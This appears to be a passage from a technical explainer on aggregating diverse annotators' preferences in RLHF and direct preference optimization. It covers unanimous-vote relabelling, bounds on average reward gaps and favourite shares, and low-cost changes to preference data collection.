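The method discards the other 97% of the data. If half of the types choose the first response 80% of the time and the other half 20%, four types all agree on 5% of pairs and ten types on 0.02%. Using only unanimous votes takes about three times as many pairs with four types, and 300 times as many with ten, to match the precision of estimating each type's reward separately and averaging.

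Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable for direct methods, such as direct preference optimization, when there are more than three types. If the loss depends on the prompt and responses only through the model being trained and its starting point, and training with it leads to the right model for every population, then the loss must ignore every split vote.

The average reward gap fixes the product of all the types' odds, but not the individual odds. The probability of a unanimous vote for the first response, divided by the probability of a unanimous vote for the second, equals this product. The probability of a split vote, divided by the same probability of a unanimous vote for the second, equals the product of only some types' odds, which can vary while the average gap stays the same. If the loss responded to split votes, this variation would push the model away from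 the correct answer in some populations. This step doesn't require more than two types, so the theorem's restriction may come from the details of the published proof.

A developer who wants both accuracy and efficiency can instead train a reward model for each type, average the rewards, and use the average to relabel the data. This uses every answer, but it requires knowing the annotators' types and takes more compute to train.

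Shirali and colleagues tested the unanimous method by relabelling HH-RLHF with three simulated types who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The method raised agreement with the true average reward from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models, and from 67.4% to 71.7% for direct training. But they redrew the three types' answers for each pair until all three agreed, so every pair supplied a usable label. A real project would have to pay annotators for the discarded answers.

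### Bounds instead of estimates

When many populations fit the votes, the developer can report the range of answers they allow. Take the pair from earlier in which the first response wins 65.2% of the votes. Without a limit on how strong preferences can be, the average gap could be any number. If nobody's gap exceeds a known limit, the range is finite:

| Largest possible gap | Range of the average gap | Vote share that guarantees a positive average |
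|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 1.25 | 56.3% |
| 5 | 0.16 to 2.28 | 63.3% |
| 10 | −1.18 to 5.30 | 73.9% |

These bounds follow from the Bradley–Terry formula and are not a published result. Each annotator is a point on a curve that relates win probability to reward gap. A population's vote and average gap are averages of these points, so they lie in the curve's convex hull, the region covered by straight lines between its points. For example, the lowest average under a limit of 3 occurs when 17% of annotators have a gap of −3 and 83% have a gap of 1.26.

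A developer could use the last column as a decision rule. If the developer assumes that no reward gap exceeds 5, which means nobody chooses one response more than 99.3% of the time, any response with at least 63.3% of the votes has the higher average reward. When the vote is closer, either response could have the higher average.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, apply bounds to a different target, the share of people whose favourite is each item. They assume that everyone follows a fixed ranking. Two of their populations give the same votes on three items:

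- A third of people rank the items 1, 2, 3, another third 2, 1, 3, and the rest 3, 1, 2.
- Two thirds rank the items 1, 2, 3, and the rest 3, 2, 1.

In both populations, item 1 beats items 2 and 3 with two thirds of the vote each, and item 2 beats item 3 by the same margin. But a third of people in the first population like item 2 best, while nobody in the second does.

The votes still limit the share of people who can have each item as their favourite. People vote for their favourite in every comparison that includes it, so the share who favour an item cannot exceed that item's lowest win rate. Item 1 is therefore the favourite of at most two thirds of people, and items 2 and 3 of at most one third each. Since the shares add up to 1, item 1 must be the favourite of at least one third. Listing the six possible rankings shows that any shares within these limits fit the votes. With more items,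 the limits can also allow shares that do not fit.

Assumptions about how people's tastes are related can narrow the range further. In *Learning Preference Distributions From Pairwise Comparisons*, Tatli, Chen and Vinayak study people who each answer one question and prefer whichever item is closer to their ideal. If the three items above lie on a line in the order 1, 2, 3, nobody can rank item 2 last, so only the second population fits the votes. If item 1 is in the middle, only the first fits, and we cannot tell from the votes which arrangement is right.

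Kim and colleagues turn their bounds into a policy by giving each item a probability proportional to its upper limit. In the three-item example, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and each group's favourite gets a probability of at least three quarters of that group's share. They also prove that, with M items, no method based only on pairwise votes can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share in all populations.

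These guarantees change when annotators choose inconsistently. In the brevity and thoroughness population, A's lowest win rate is 56%, although 60% of annotators value A most. The lowest win rate limits how often A would come first on a given occasion, but not the share of annotators who value it most. If each type picks its favourite at least 80% of the time, dividing 56% by 0.8 gives a valid upper limit of 70% on that share. The policy would also produce the vague response C 24% of the time, even though neither type likes it best.

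In a test on rankings of 20 films, Kim and colleagues found that the policy gave every group's favourite at least 49% of its proportional share, while ordinary RLHF gave some favourites no chance. However, the policy had a lower win rate against a random choice of film, 60% compared with 78% for RLHF. Developers can choose a compromise between the two by adjusting a tuning parameter.

### The cheapest changes to data collection

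Small changes to the questions can replace many of these assumptions. They differ in what they make identifiable:

| Change | What becomes identifiable | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Store an annotator identifier | Almost any few types, if people answer three random pairs from a large enough shared pool | Nothing new if each person answers once |
| Ask the same person about the same pair again | Persistent disagreement on that pair | The average reward gap, and the types behind the disagreement |
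| Ask the same person about a different pair | The whole population, if rewards are linear and features vary enough | One particular person's preferences |
| Offer a third response | Opposite types, and almost any two types on four items | Whether similar responses caused the apparent types |
| Allow annotators to abstain | The share of answers that express no preference | Whether the other disagreements are lasting |

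Recording annotator identifiers takes almost no extra work when annotators already answer many questions, and the identifiers are most useful if the developer also assigns some shared prompts at random.

We can compare the other changes using two of the populations that split 65.2% to 34.8%. In one, 70% of annotators have a gap of +2 and 30% have a gap of −2, while in the other, 40% have a gap of +2 and the rest are indifferent. Adding the third response described earlier distinguishes the two populations after about 330 choices. Asking each annotator the same question twice takes only about 30 annotators, if they don't answer the second time from memory. An abstain button could distinguish the populations after a handful of answers, but only if indifferent people use it.

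Measuring abstentions also generally takes fewer answers than measuring persistent disagreement, because the developer can count abstentions directly instead of inferring them from correlations. For the 360 simulated questions described earlier, the guarantee of Saravanan and colleagues requires about 1,300 answers per question with an abstain option, a small fraction of what it requires for persistent disagreement.
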